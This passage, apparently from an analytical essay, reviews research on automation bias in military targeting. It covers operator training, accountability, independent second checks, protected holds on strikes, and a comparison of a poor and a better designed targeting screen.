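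These groups were small. The test also came straight after the training, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias in either beginners or experts. The experiment is consistent with this, since training reduced one kind of error but didn't eliminate it.

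Operators who doubt an aid may still follow it when it is wrong. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, the students in the gauge-monitoring experiment thought the aid's directions were right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. They underestimated the aid's accuracy and still followed most of its wrong directions. Failure training should therefore build a habit of checking particular outputs rather than a general suspicion of machines, which would also lead operators to reject good advice.

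Training also goes out of date when the software changes. In December 2023, Tesla sent an update to two million cars to discourage drivers from misusing the automatic steering. Owners received no training, only a written summary that they could ignore. Kahn and colleagues report that the following April, the US road-safety regulator opened a new investigation that covered the update. They recommend formal standards for what users must understand about a system. An armed force could require operators to requalify after each major update, since an analyst who has learned that the old version confuses tractors with launchers may not know which objects the new one confuses.

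### Accountability for accuracy

If people follow a machine partly to save effort, making them answer for their decisions might encourage them to check its output. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But an analyst whose superiors ask only how many targets are ready has a reason to check less.

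In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

The results with professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance in a simulator. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more, but they may have been more careful people. Emphasising responsibility did not increase checking in the study of job candidates either.

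One possible explanation is that professionals already feel responsible, so a reminder adds nothing. If so, an armed force would gain more by making checks quicker than by threatening people who skip them. Accountability can also backfire if officers face an inquiry for wrongly overruling the software but can blame the software when they wrongly follow it, because following it is then safer for their careers.

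### Independent verification

Skitka's NASA report describes an experiment that tested another common safeguard, adding a second person. According to the published results, students working in pairs were just as likely as students working alone to miss events that the aid missed (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong directions (errors of commission). Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

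A second person who sees the same screen may therefore add little. A second analyst's check is more useful if they work from different evidence and don't see the software's label. They would receive the coordinates and the question "What is here?" instead of "Do you agree that this is a barracks?" Any disagreement would go to someone with time to resolve it.

This roughly doubles the analysts' work, so a busy staff may be tempted to check only a sample. Suppose 2 percent of nominations are wrong and a second analyst checks 50 out of 1,000. The sample has about a 64 percent chance of containing at least one error. Finding one could alert the staff to a problem with the software, but about 19 of the 20 expected errors would remain on the list. Sampling is a reasonable way to monitor software, but it can't replace checking each building before a strike.

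### Protected authority to refuse

Verification accomplishes little if the person who finds a problem can't stop the strike. A force could let any reviewer place a hold on a target and require a named senior officer to give written reasons for lifting the hold. It could also keep the number of holds out of performance reviews, so that reviewers aren't penalized for placing them.

Writing about decisions to go to war, Heng argues that governments should train people to challenge assumptions, and that audit trails and institutional culture can help manage automation bias. These are proposals, and there seem to be no experiments on whether a protected right to refuse improves military decisions.

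A mistaken hold could let a launcher escape and fire on a town. For targets that may move within minutes, a hold could therefore expire unless a second person confirms it. Fixed targets, such as buildings, don't need this exception.

### Testing the operator and the software together

Armed forces could find out which of these measures work by testing people and software together before fielding a system. The test would give similar operators the same cases with and without the software, and would also score the software alone. The National Intelligence University advises managers to optimise how well the person and the AI perform together, as well as the AI's own error rates.

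The results should separate cases where the software is right from cases where it is wrong. In the meal experiment, a single average would have hidden the large difference in how people handled wrong advice.

Testers have to plan how to collect enough cases in which the software is wrong. If it errs 2 percent of the time, they need about 2,500 ordinary recommendations to get 50 errors. They can plant errors to save time, but would need to spread them over several weeks of exercises so that operators don't become unusually alert.

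Questionnaires about trust in automation are not an adequate substitute for observing how operators use it. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, compared aviators' stated trust in automation with their use of it in a simulated multitasking exercise, and concluded that stated trust wasn't enough to predict their behaviour.

### One screen, designed twice

A poorly designed targeting screen might show a two-storey building as number 14 on a list of 200 targets, marked in red as "Barracks, 94%". The 94% is the confidence that the image matches a database entry, which is based on a ten-year-old observation. The analyst needs four clicks to find this information. Approving the target takes one click, while rejecting it requires a written justification. A counter at the top compares the day's approvals with a goal. The design encourages approval at every step, although the analyst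 can formally refuse.

In the better design, the screen first shows the newest image without a label. The analyst records what the building appears to be before seeing the database entry. The screen lists the evidence for and against military use, with the date of each observation, and marks the building's current use as unverified. It also shows which protected-site checks the software has run and which it couldn't.

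A second analyst identifies the building from public maps and local directories without seeing the label. If the two analysts disagree, the commander sees both answers. Approving the target and placing a hold on it take the same number of clicks, and there is no counter. In training, both analysts saw the software mislabel buildings and fail to flag a school.

The better screen takes longer to use. If each target takes 40 minutes of staff time instead of five, one person's eight-hour shift covers 12 targets instead of 96. A commander who wants 1,000 targets in a day would have to find many more staff, begin much earlier or accept a shorter list. If a launcher is about to fire, a crew would have to skip some steps and rely more on limits a commander set beforehand.

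The evidence for the design's features comes from very different groups of people.

| Measure | Who took part in the tests |
|---|---|
| Evidence for and against | Expert US Navy teams, as part of a larger display |
| Detailed explanations | Israeli military personnel, but only for willingness to approve; doctors and others for accuracy |
| Criticism of the operator's own answer | Medical technologists |
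| Advice after the operator's answer | Members of the public and doctors |
| Practice with failures | Engineering students |
| Accountability | Students and airline pilots |
| A second person | Students |
| Dates on evidence, protected refusal | Apparently nobody |

West Point cadets also answered before seeing advice, but the researchers didn't compare them with cadets who saw the advice first, so the study doesn't test the effect of delaying it. The drone study shows how operators respond to different alarm errors, but its abstract doesn't describe the participants as military. Even research on defence tasks often uses civilians. In one study that Romeo and Conti classify under defence, 160 undergraduates managed simulated uninhabited vehicles. Giving them feedback on how well their trust matched the system's reliability didn't help.

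Nobody seems to have tested these measures together either, and they could interfere with one another. For example, an analyst who knows that a colleague will check the same building may look at it less carefully, and one who must answer first on every target may start entering "barracks" out of habit.
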